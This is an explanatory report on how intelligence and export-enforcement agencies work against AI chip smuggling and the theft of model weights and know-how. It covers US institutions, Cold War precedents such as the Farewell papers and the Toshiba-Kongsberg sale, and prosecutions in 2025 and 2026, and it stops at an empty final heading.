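# How intelligence services help prevent the theft of AI model weights and the illicit export of chips and know-how

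## What states try to acquire, and which services try to stop them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on specialised chips, the machines and factories that make them, and engineers who know how to turn computing power into a capable model. The United States and a few allies hold most of the supply, and since 2022 Washington has restricted what China may buy. A state that cannot buy what it wants may smuggle it, hack into a company that has it, recruit an insider, or collect enough of a model's answers to train a rival model. Intelligence and security services try to stop all of these methods. Most of the public evidence about that work comes from the United States and its allies and concerns China. The Chinese government denies running a campaign of theft and objects to the restrictions.

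### Chips, weights and know-how

An AI chip is a processor that performs a vast number of simple calculations at once, as building and running a large model requires. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres. Because chips are physical objects, someone has to order, pay for, ship and install them, and each step leaves records and witnesses. Chipmaking machines are harder still to hide. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and they need its engineers to keep them running.

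In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, Feith lists five ways China might get around a ban on chip sales: buying, renting, smuggling, stealing or building. Renting means paying for time on chips that sit legally in another country, so no hardware goes to China. Building means acquiring the machines and skills to make chips at home. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, favours tight controls, and his figures should be read with that in mind. He says the best American chips are roughly five times as powerful as China's best. He also cites an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, may produce this year only one or two per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States, a gap that would give China a strong motive to smuggle chips.

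Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) may be very expensive to train, but its weights can be copied like any other file. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and seizing a stolen copy cannot guarantee that no others remain. RAND, a US research institute, grades the protection of weights on five levels, from SL1 against amateurs to SL5 against the most capable states. A stolen model still needs chips to run on, so the theft of weights is linked to the smuggling of hardware.

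Know-how is the knowledge people carry in their heads and notes, such as how to keep a chip factory's output free of defects, or which AI training methods work and which waste months. Knowledge about training methods is usually called algorithmic insights. Know-how leaves with employees when they change jobs, usually legally, which makes theft hard to distinguish from an ordinary career move. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers and training its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

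States also acquire technology by means other than outright theft. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) lists research collaborations and investment schemes alongside insiders and cyber espionage as techniques that competitors have used. It also lists "gray-zone" methods, such as a foreign government's demand that a company transfer technology or keep its data in the country. A company that agrees to such terms breaks no law and triggers no security alert.

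### How export controls work

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them for civilian goods with military uses. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the end user (who will finally hold it) and the end use (what they will use it for). BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under a licence, which it usually refuses.

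The end user can matter more than the product, as with sales of ordinary hard disk drives to Huawei. *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* (Kurland, 2024), testimony to a Senate subcommittee by a senior BIS enforcement official, describes how Seagate kept shipping millions of the drives to Huawei without a licence after its two main competitors had publicly stopped. BIS fined Seagate $300 million, the largest penalty the bureau had ever imposed on its own.

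The rules define knowledge broadly, to include "an awareness of a high probability" that the goods are going somewhere forbidden, which weakens sellers' common defense that they did not know. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* (2025), the lawyer Michael Huneke identifies Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, as the first significant corporate case to rest on that broad definition. BIS fined Cadence $95 million in July 2025, as part of a $140 million settlement that included a guilty plea. The definition matters for intelligence work because a company will find it much harder to plead ignorance once an official has warned it about a customer.

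After the sale, BIS can send officials to check that the goods are at the location and with the recipient listed in the paperwork. According to Kurland, it made over 1,500 of these end-use checks in more than 60 countries in 2023, a record for the bureau. Most concerned evasion by Russia and Iran through third countries, or exports to China. The weakness of these checks is that the host government has to let the inspectors in. China had allowed no check for over two years when BIS announced a new rule in October 2022. If a government doesn't arrange a check within 60 days, BIS may now put the unchecked company on its Unverified List, which tightens the conditions for selling to it. After another 60 days without a check, the company may be added to the Entity List. Over the next year and a half, BIS completed more than 130 checks in China. It had 11 export control officers posted abroad at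 the time, and they covered every controlled product from aircraft parts to chips.

### What a service can do that a company cannot

Four kinds of work overlap here, but they have different roles. Suppose a recruiter is courting an engineer at an AI company on behalf of a foreign state. Foreign intelligence collection, the gathering of secrets abroad, might reveal that the recruiter works for a spy service and what his superiors want. Counterintelligence officers, who work to detect, understand and disrupt other states' spying, might follow him for months to learn who else he has met. Law enforcement needs evidence of a crime that will hold up in open court. The company's own security staff can limit which files the engineer opens and notice if he downloads a thousand of them on a Sunday.

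The aims conflict because an arrest ends the surveillance and alerts the other side, while more surveillance may let more material leak. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, explains in NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026) that many cases run for years and end with a quiet expulsion. She would rather count the networks that a service exposed and halted than the spies it arrested. The work is very hard to judge from outside, partly because a missed theft of technology, unlike most missed bomb plots, may never come to light.

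Intelligence services have secret sources abroad, which companies and customs offices lack. A customs officer sees a form that names a trading firm in a third country, but an informant or an intercepted message may show who is paying that firm. Services can also have legal powers that companies don't. With a court's approval, the FBI can tap a telephone or search a house, whereas an employer can do little more than dismiss someone and sue. A service can also compare reports from many victims. Strange traffic on one company's network may look like an isolated oddity, but an agency that hears of the same traffic from six companies can recognize a campaign and warn others.

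Intelligence services are mostly not present where the technology is, which leaves a large gap in their coverage. During the Second World War the United States kept its atomic secrets in government laboratories, and Soviet spies still got in. Feith points out that employees of today's AI labs travel, publish, change jobs and work with outside contractors, and that the government has no systematic way of noticing when a small company has become worth spying on. Too often, he argues, officials learn of it because the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in. Services are also limited in what they can share, because passing on what they know may reveal how they found out.

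### The American agencies

The table covers the main US bodies. Other countries divide the work differently.

| Body | Part in this work |
|---|---|
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Leads counterintelligence inside the United States; can investigate, watch and arrest |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts foreign communications and helps to secure sensitive US systems; its AI Security Center works with AI companies |
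| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Recruits secret sources abroad and analyses what they report; has no police powers |
| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) | Oversees 18 intelligence agencies and units and coordinates what they collect |
| National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) | Part of the DNI's office; coordinates counterintelligence across government and warns companies and universities |
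| BIS export enforcement | Commerce Department agents and analysts who can inspect and detain shipments, issue subpoenas, make arrests and check goods abroad |

BIS draws on intelligence when it refuses licences and picks companies for the Entity List, though it is not an intelligence agency itself. BIS and the Justice Department jointly lead the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which Kurland described in 2024 as teams of agents and prosecutors in 17 places, with a group of analysts in Washington supporting them.

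Several of these bodies have changed a good deal since January 2025. The FBI already had a heavy workload. In 2022 its director said it had more than 2,000 open investigations into suspected Chinese attempts to take US information or technology. In October 2026 five people familiar with the matter told NPR that counterintelligence squads in many of the 56 field offices had only 50 to 60 per cent of their posts filled, because managers had moved people to immigration and violent crime. The FBI called this false and said it had expanded its counterintelligence task forces to more than 1,500 personnel. That total includes staff from other agencies and from state and local government, so it doesn't show how many FBI agents remain on the squads. *Kash Patel gutted FBI counterintelligence team tasked with tracking Iranian threats* (Rabinowitz, 2026) cites unnamed people who say that many offices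 in the Justice Department's National Security Division have lost at least half their employees.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has shrunk too. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, dissolved its centres for counterproliferation and for cyber threat intelligence and moved their functions elsewhere in the office, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. ODNI argued that the cyber centre was redundant because other analysts already followed cyber threats. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) reported plans to cut or close the NCSC as well, but it survived, and by May 2026 it had taken over duties from a dissolved centre on foreign influence, according to Defense One (2026). Five rounds of layoffs followed in the summer of 2026. GovCon Wire's *Jay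 Clayton Confirmed as Director of National Intelligence* (2026) puts the loss at roughly 30 per cent of staff, though ClearanceJobs (2026) notes that the acting director never disclosed the starting headcount.

Lawmakers and officials disagree about who should direct American counterintelligence. A House bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, would create a National Counterintelligence Center. The House committee planned to put the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) in charge of all counterintelligence, including the FBI's. The FBI objected strongly, Marcus reported in *'Patel needs to wake up'* in December 2025, and DNI Gabbard's office then said that she also opposed the bill, in line with the administration.

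Jay Clayton, the director since July 2026, also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). By late November he was also chairing the White House Super Intelligence Force and serving as acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Holding all these roles may shorten the path from a secret report to a policy decision, but it also gives one person a great deal of work with a reduced staff.

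Legal powers have also been unsettled. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US communications companies without a warrant for each target. MeriTalk noted that Congress still had to consider renewing Section 702 when the Senate confirmed Clayton, and the Washington Examiner's *Jay Clayton confirmed as Trump's new director of national intelligence* (2026) described a "record-long lapse" in spying powers.

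### The orders behind the work

The October 2024 memorandum, also known as NSM-25, was the first presidential document to give the intelligence services a detailed task in this area. Biden gave White House staff and the DNI's office 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities, to help agencies better spot foreign threats to American AI and chipmaking. The DNI's office had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise them. Biden also directed the committee that screens foreign investment to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or other proprietary insights.

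President Trump signed a replacement for NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the earlier memorandum. Between the two, in July 2025, the White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a set of recommendations. One is that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the intelligence agencies help leading AI developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders. Another is for new technical standards for high-security data centres, meant for military and intelligence use.

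The plan calls for Commerce to work with the intelligence agencies to find the places through which chips might leak, according to CM Trade Law's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It also calls for Commerce to explore features that would let an advanced chip verify its own location. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025) reports that some specialists doubt this idea, arguing that a mandate would be hard to carry out and could push buyers towards chips from other countries.

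The 2026 memorandum is firmer about the labs. It gave the NSA, the DNI and the departments of defence and energy 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The partnerships may cover threat intelligence, mock attacks, staff vetting and data-centre security. A separate clause directs the DNI to prioritise collecting intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States. The published text contains nothing like the 2024 list of weak points in the supply chain and does not mention export controls, although it provides for a classified annex. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) noted in July that the White House had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI comparable to the one it had ordered for quantum research.

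## What intelligence did for export controls in the Cold War

Since 2024, American presidents have issued orders on the assumption that intelligence agencies can help keep technology out of a rival's hands. The best-documented test of that assumption dates from 1981, when a KGB officer gave the West his service's records of how it acquired foreign technology. Western officials could for once compare their fears with Soviet files, but even the people who read those files disagreed about how much good the disclosure did.

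During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members, which included the United States, Japan and most of the NATO countries, agreed on a list of goods to keep from communist states. According to the US National Academies, CoCom was based on an informal agreement from 1949. Each member issued its own licences, so the United States depended on officials in countries such as Japan and Norway to notice false declarations.

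### The Farewell papers

In 1970 the KGB created Directorate T to collect foreign science and technology. Its officers abroad were known as Line X. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives an insider's account of what followed. Gus Weiss was a White House economist who had led the study behind President Nixon's 1974 decision to bar sales of the most powerful computers to communist countries.

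At that time no US agency had instructions to look for technology theft, and few had sources who could have reported it. Weiss and a handful of colleagues had only anecdotes. For example, about a third of the 100 members of one Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a Soviet visitor to Boeing had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Nobody was collecting evidence of a grand design, so when Weiss's group asked for help, intelligence officials truthfully replied that they had none.

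The evidence came from Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, a 53-year-old engineer whose job was to assess what Directorate T brought in. He already had a French contact named Prévost, who also worked for France's counterespionage service, the DST, and had once helped him hide an embarrassing incident from Soviet officials in Paris (Oleson, 2024). Vetrov photographed some 4,000 KGB documents for the French, who gave him the code name Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, and the papers went to the CIA.

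The Farewell documents listed the Soviet organisations involved and summarised what Directorate T had sought, what it had obtained and what it still lacked. They also named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and gave over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. Export officials could use the unmet requests to decide which products to guard next, and host governments could use the names to decide whom to expel.

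The CIA sent its deputy director to brief the NATO governments. Weiss credits those meetings with the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and with the collapse of Line X in Europe. The Pentagon later counted 141 Soviets expelled from 25 countries in 1983. The two totals are not directly comparable, because Weiss includes sources and people who were only exposed, while some of the 141 may have had nothing to do with Vetrov. By then the West had lost Vetrov as a source. Around January 1982 he stabbed a KGB colleague to death in a Moscow park, and the investigators who arrested him discovered his spying. The Soviet authorities executed him in 1983.

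Weiss wrote that Soviet technology collection "would not recover", but a panel that reviewed the secret evidence for the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) concluded that it had "continued unabated" between 1985 and 1990. The panel is the more reliable source, because Weiss was judging a response he had helped to design. Both could be partly right, since Line X was only one network. Weiss concedes that some Soviet military intelligence officers escaped exposure, and the East European services were still collecting for Moscow. The expulsions probably did serious damage to the KGB's part of the effort without stopping Soviet collection as a whole.

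### Counting what the Soviets took

In September 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense published much of what the US government had learned in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*. The paper named no author, but Robert Gates, the CIA's head of analysis, hinted at the agency's role when he sent out a copy. He wrote in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the recipient "may find the graphics and style familiar". According to the National Academies, the information had come from Farewell.

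The paper describes how Soviet weapons designers in twelve industries requested the Western technology they wanted. The powerful Military Industrial Commission (VPK) compiled their requests into a list, set a maximum price for each item and assigned it to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU) or other collectors. Documents on the control system of the US space shuttle, for example, were worth more than 50,000 roubles, or roughly $140,000. At the end of each year, the ministries reported how useful the deliveries had been.

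In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors met about a third of them. Each year they obtained 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents. Soviet military research used about half the hardware and a fifth of the documents. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years in developing a radar.

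About 90 per cent of the documents the Soviets collected were unclassified, and many came from commercial databases and scientific conferences. Yet the Soviet services and their East European partners were involved in about 90 per cent of the acquisitions that Moscow rated most significant. Classification could therefore protect only a small share of the documents, but counterintelligence had a chance of stopping many of the most significant acquisitions.

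Most of the figures on benefits began as claims by Soviet managers. The American analysts acknowledged that these managers tended to inflate savings to make themselves look good, but still thought the totals conservative. The headline claim that Western technology helped 5,000 Soviet military projects a year is also less precise than it sounds. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said when he presented the paper that the technology had raised the "technical level" in 66 per cent of the projects and had shortened or eliminated a stage of research in 27 per cent. The larger number supported his argument that the West was subsidising the Soviet military.

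The success rate is also uncertain. Weiss puts it at two-thirds to three-quarters of requests, while the 1985 Pentagon paper puts it at one-third a year. The difference may arise because unmet requests stayed on the list, so collectors could obtain an item they had missed the year before. The Pentagon paper treats the unmet two-thirds as a strong sign that Western controls and security worked. That is reasonable, but collectors could also have failed because they were incompetent or because they could not keep up with the number of requests, which was growing by about 15 per cent a year.

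There is also no agreed measure of how far behind the Soviets were. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that illegal purchases of chipmaking equipment had helped to cut the Soviet lag in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years to four to six. Weiss quotes Roald Sagdeev, Gorbachev's science adviser, who put the lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years. These estimates are too far apart to show precisely how many years the thefts saved the Soviets or how long the controls delayed them.

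### The sabotage claim

In January 1982 Weiss proposed another use for the shopping list to William Casey, the director of the CIA. The United States would supply Line X with doctored versions of the products it wanted, which would look genuine and fail later. He thought the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen. By his account, the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI carried it out with help from American companies. Altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went onto a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted a tractor factory.

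A more dramatic version, now better known, is that sabotaged software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. The columnist William Safire helped to spread it, writing in a column carried by the Taipei Times (2004) that a CIA campaign of computer sabotage had caused "a huge explosion in Siberia". His account has some support, because he knew Weiss, who had worked down the hall from him in the Nixon White House, and Weiss had already written in a CIA journal about tampering with pipeline equipment.

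Weiss's account casts doubt on the explosion, because he mentions turbines rather than software and describes no explosion. He was listing the operation's triumphs, so he had good reason to include what would have been the biggest one. Secrecy rules may have stopped him, but that is a guess. The evidence for the operation as a whole is stronger, though Weiss's claims about it are also hard to check. He lists the Soviet space shuttle among the results and calls it a rejected NASA design, while the 1985 paper presents the shuttle as a Soviet success, built years faster with the help of unclassified NASA documents. This contradiction doesn't settle who was right, because an official paper could hardly have revealed a deception that was still running. The CIA probably did pass faulty goods to the Soviets, but the explosion remains unproven.

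### How the CIA supported export officials

CIA director William Casey reported to the Senate intelligence committee in the *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981) that the intelligence agencies had "only had a marginal role" in controlling technology. Their one specific legal duty was to help the Commerce Department find out whether a controlled product was already available abroad. Otherwise they supported export officials who asked, and treated technology control as a secondary priority at best.

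Casey set up a Technology Transfer Assessment Center inside the CIA and, in December 1981, the Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee to coordinate all the agencies. Weiss attributes the sudden interest to Farewell. Casey's letter shows that senators had been pressing him since earlier that year, so Farewell was probably only part of the reason.

The CIA's *Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee (TTIC)* (1982), an internal memo, describes how the committee worked. One subcommittee dealt with export licences and suspected diversions, and another, dating from the mid-1950s, dealt with visitors from communist countries. Both met monthly, and their working groups met more often. Staff came from the CIA, the FBI and the Customs Service. The committee could give a single opinion on behalf of all the agencies when the Commerce Department was considering a sale or the State Department was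 considering a scientific visit. It also passed reports of suspected smuggling to investigators and supplied material for American diplomats to use with other governments. It had no power to refuse a licence, and the departments it advised could put trade or diplomacy ahead of its advice.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

While the CIA was building this system, a Japanese company and a Norwegian one were arranging a notorious illegal sale to the Soviet Union. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections, approached a small Tokyo trading firm called Wako Koeki, which brought in Toshiba Machine. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four machines for shaping ship propellers, each two storeys high, for $17.4 million. The machines could move along nine axes at once, which let them carve large, smooth propellers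 that make a submarine quieter and harder to track. CoCom rules prohibited the sale of machines with more than two.

The companies evaded the rule with false paperwork. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry it was selling a simpler two-axis model. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls and told the Norwegian ministry they were for less capable equipment. Once the machines reached Leningrad, Kongsberg employees restored them to full capability, according to The Christian Science Monitor. In 1984 Toshiba Machine shipped four smaller machines as "drilling machines", and the Japanese ministry again asked no questions.

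Accounts conflict over who exposed the sales. In one, a Wako Koeki employee tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then reported them to CoCom in Paris. In the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the cause. King's College London says both may have played a part. The declassified text of *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA analyst whose name the agency has removed, does not mention a whistleblower. According to the paper, the first intelligence arrived in early to mid-1986, far too late to stop the shipments, as at least two of the machines had been in place for more than two years.

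Getting an ally to act took another year. The United States took the first reports to the Japanese government in 1986, and it denied the allegations. An American official returned in December with fuller evidence, which the Japanese government rejected, relying on information from Toshiba. The United States then raised the matter at a CoCom meeting in January 1987. Norway began a serious investigation within weeks. Japan opened one only after the American press reported the story, and it admitted the violation that summer.

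Vetrov's papers had probably been of little help, because he was arrested before the machines shipped and the papers mainly concerned the VPK's orders for samples and blueprints. The Soviets ran a separate programme to buy production equipment in bulk through traders. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part in such diversions. Many deals went through independent brokers, who met their customers in Moscow and had little contact with Soviet officers in the West. The Pentagon suggested in its paper that customs and police work might be more effective against these brokers than counterintelligence. Richard Mueller, a West German broker, tried to send seven advanced American computers to the Soviet Union through South Africa in 1983. Sweden and West Germany seized much of the shipment.

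The harm from the propeller machines is as uncertain as the savings the VPK recorded. King's College London cites claims of anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion in damage to the US Navy, a range too wide to be of much use. The company replied that the Soviets already had such technology from France, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Norwegian investigators also suspected firms in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain of similar sales, the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported. If they were right, catching Toshiba Machine in time would have helped the Navy less than the Pentagon claimed, and CoCom's controls had been failing for longer than anyone admitted.

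The CIA analyst was then caught in a trade dispute. In August 1987 the agency reported strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, had sent chip technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Japanese government denied it. Members of Congress wanted to punish Toshiba, while the Reagan administration wanted to protect relations with Japan, and both sides leaked whatever helped them. A Pentagon official complained that the CIA should report only what it could prove in court. The agency could seldom have warned anyone in time under that standard. Congress passed sanctions a year later.

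### What carries over to AI

A list of what a rival wants but can't get would be as useful now as it was in 1981, because it could show which chipmaking parts or training methods a foreign programme lacks, and so where to concentrate protection. But Farewell was a volunteer, and no service can count on getting another. A decade after his papers arrived, the National Academies panel knew of no comparable source that had been made public. The brokers' business was more like today's chip smuggling, because chips, like Mueller's computers, have to be shipped and signed for.

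Soviet engineers who had the F-18 papers still needed years to design and build their own radar, and the West could use those years to move ahead. But a thief who stole model weights and had enough chips could run the model almost at once. The first intelligence about the Toshiba deliveries came roughly three years after they began, and most models stay at the frontier for less time than that. Expelling diplomats also does not stop hackers who work from their home country.

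The technology's owners have changed too. Many of the VPK's targets were defence contractors, which the Soviets considered difficult because they were subject to government security rules. The leading AI companies developed largely outside such rules, and the 2026 presidential memorandum can only offer partnership to willing companies.

The largest difference from the Cold War is that CoCom's members traded far less with the Soviet bloc than they now do with China. Marks (2023) notes that CoCom ended in 1994 and that China has spent about five decades integrating thoroughly into the world economy. He argues that American controls alone will not be enough, and that the United States should lead its allies in building a new CoCom with effective enforcement. Agreement would be harder now because each member would have more sales to lose. Even in the original CoCom, Japan twice rejected American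 evidence to protect a $17 million sale.

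## How intelligence finds and stops diverted chips

Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced AI chips, sells them mainly for use in servers, heavy computers that commonly hold eight chips each. Diversion means moving a server, after a legal sale, to a user or country that no licence covers. A smuggler needs a seller, a bank, a trucker and a warehouse to do this, and each ends up with a record of the deal. Each record may look like ordinary trade until someone compares it with the others.

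### The route of a diverted server

A smuggler first needs a buyer whom the seller can lawfully supply. In the Operation Gatekeeper case, the conspirators allegedly bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, people who buy in their own name for someone else. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they falsely claimed that the goods were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. After such an order, the seller has serial numbers, a delivery address and the customer's stated plans. A seller should be concerned if a five-person firm orders hundreds of servers and can't say which data centre will house them.

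The buyer is often a shell company, a firm that exists on paper but does little business. Company registers show when it was founded, who its directors are and which other firms share its address. Some fronts are harder to spot because they do real business. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes smugglers who set up working cloud companies in third countries, buy chips in bulk and send only some of them on to China.

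The Chinese customer also has to pay for the chips. One Texas company in the Gatekeeper case received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. American banks must report suspicious payments to the Treasury, so a transfer like that may be recorded in government files even if the bank's staff know nothing about export controls.

The chips next go to a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport and customs papers for others. In the Gatekeeper case, workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company called SANDKYAN, while the export papers described generic computer parts. Other smugglers have relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to press reports that CNAS collected. A customs officer may notice that a shipment is too heavy for its declared contents, and the warehouse workers know what they relabelled.

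The servers then usually stop in a third country. If they leave again, customs there may have a record of the export. If they reportedly stay, they should be running somewhere, and thousands of AI servers need megawatts of electricity and a lot of cooling equipment. Satellite images can show whether the site has enough power equipment and cooling, but not what is inside a finished building.

The final user of a diverted chip is the hardest party to identify from outside China. CNAS found 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips on three online marketplaces, some with photographs. Such listings might lead an investigator to a reseller, but finding out which laboratory or military institute bought the chips will more often take an informant or an intercepted message.

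### From a secret report to an official action

Chung (2025), a former US intelligence officer, writes in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* that little of this intelligence reaches export officials routinely. He says BIS depends on one-off reports that arrive by email, in briefing books or by telephone. Its Information Triage Unit reviews intelligence on foreign buyers, but he considers such resources scarce and underused. The CIA, the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images, could map smuggling routes continuously, something BIS cannot do with its own resources.

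Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a buyer in Shenzhen complains to a broker that 40 servers have arrived with damaged cases. The message gives analysts little beyond the broker's name, but a company register connects him with a trading firm in Malaysia, and the seller's records show that the firm ordered 400 servers for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. A bank report traces the firm's money to Hong Kong, and a satellite image shows a car park at the data centre's address. Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation, since firms borrow in Hong Kong and clerks mistype addresses, but together they make a lead worth investigating.

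The broker would change phones if he learned of the intercept, so an analyst has to keep it secret. The analyst writes a shorter version of the report below what officials call a tear line, originally the place where a reader could tear the page and pass on the less secret half. This version might say only that the Malaysian firm is suspected of buying for users in China. BIS can act on that, and a seller who receives it can hold the next shipment. But the seller has to take the warning on trust, and can easily ignore a vague one about a large customer.

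Chung also proposes declassifying general patterns, such as the names shell companies tend to use and the ports smugglers ship through. Exporters could then recognise front companies that no agency has noticed yet. The advice would become less useful over time, because smugglers would read it too.

Officials' next steps depend on how much evidence they have. They can request an end-use check on suspicion alone, but the host government must agree to the check. BIS can refuse a licence, or tell a seller that a particular sale now requires one. Its agents can detain a suspicious shipment at an American port while they investigate, and can seize it if they establish a violation.

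Officials from several departments can put a foreign firm on the Entity List if they have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it threatens American security or foreign policy. They don't have to publish the underlying intelligence or win a trial. But a smuggler can evade a listing by registering a new company within days. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change from 10 November. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) gives 10 November 2026 as the date set for the rule's return. Even in force, the rule wouldn't cover a shell company that a smuggler's relative owns on paper.

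A criminal conviction requires far more, because the accused can examine the evidence and question witnesses. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge may let prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary, but only if the summary gives the defendant substantially the same ability to defend himself. If the judge rejects the summary, the government must reveal the secret or risk losing the evidence, and sometimes the whole charge.

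Investigators therefore try to rebuild the case from evidence they can make public. They subpoena the bank, search the warehouse or persuade one conspirator to testify against the others. This may take a year or more, and the servers may keep moving in the meantime.

### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of the Texas company in the Gatekeeper case, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. He faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026. The Department of Justice announced his plea in December 2025, along with the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash and charges against two other businessmen.

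The department did not say in its announcement what first drew investigators to the network, but the charges show that federal agents detained some of the goods while the conspirators were still at work. Prosecutors accuse one of the two businessmen, Benlin Yuan, of directing discussions about a false story to get the goods released. Detaining a shipment can therefore produce evidence as well as stop the shipment, if investigators can find out how the owners react.

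A much larger case followed in March 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* lists Jay Clayton, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan and now the Director of National Intelligence, among the officials who announced it. All three defendants had ties to a large server maker, which press reports widely identify as Super Micro Computer. The company is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

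According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the conspirators repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of the purchases, not the amount known to have reached China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025.

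In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage. According to the indictment, the servers had already gone to China. The broker Ting-Wei Sun and an associate had allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers in their place, using a hair dryer to help move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels could miss the swap, but switching on a few machines chosen at random would probably expose it.

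Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The case against him included his false statements to the inspector. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive. It is unclear whether a tip, a bank report or secret intelligence led the officer to that warehouse.

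Later in March, prosecutors charged three more people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips through Thailand, according to NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged* (2026). On 1 October 2026, agents arrested the owner of a Californian computer company for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* identifies him as Greg Lui and says the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore to buyers including the Chinese government. It also reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

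The alleged shipments in the Lui case took place in 2023 and 2024, so the buyers may have used the machines for two years before anyone was arrested. Prison terms can also be short. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a sentence of a year and a day for a defendant in California. Arrests may discourage other brokers and reveal their methods, but they come too late to keep these chips out of use.

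### How many chips get through

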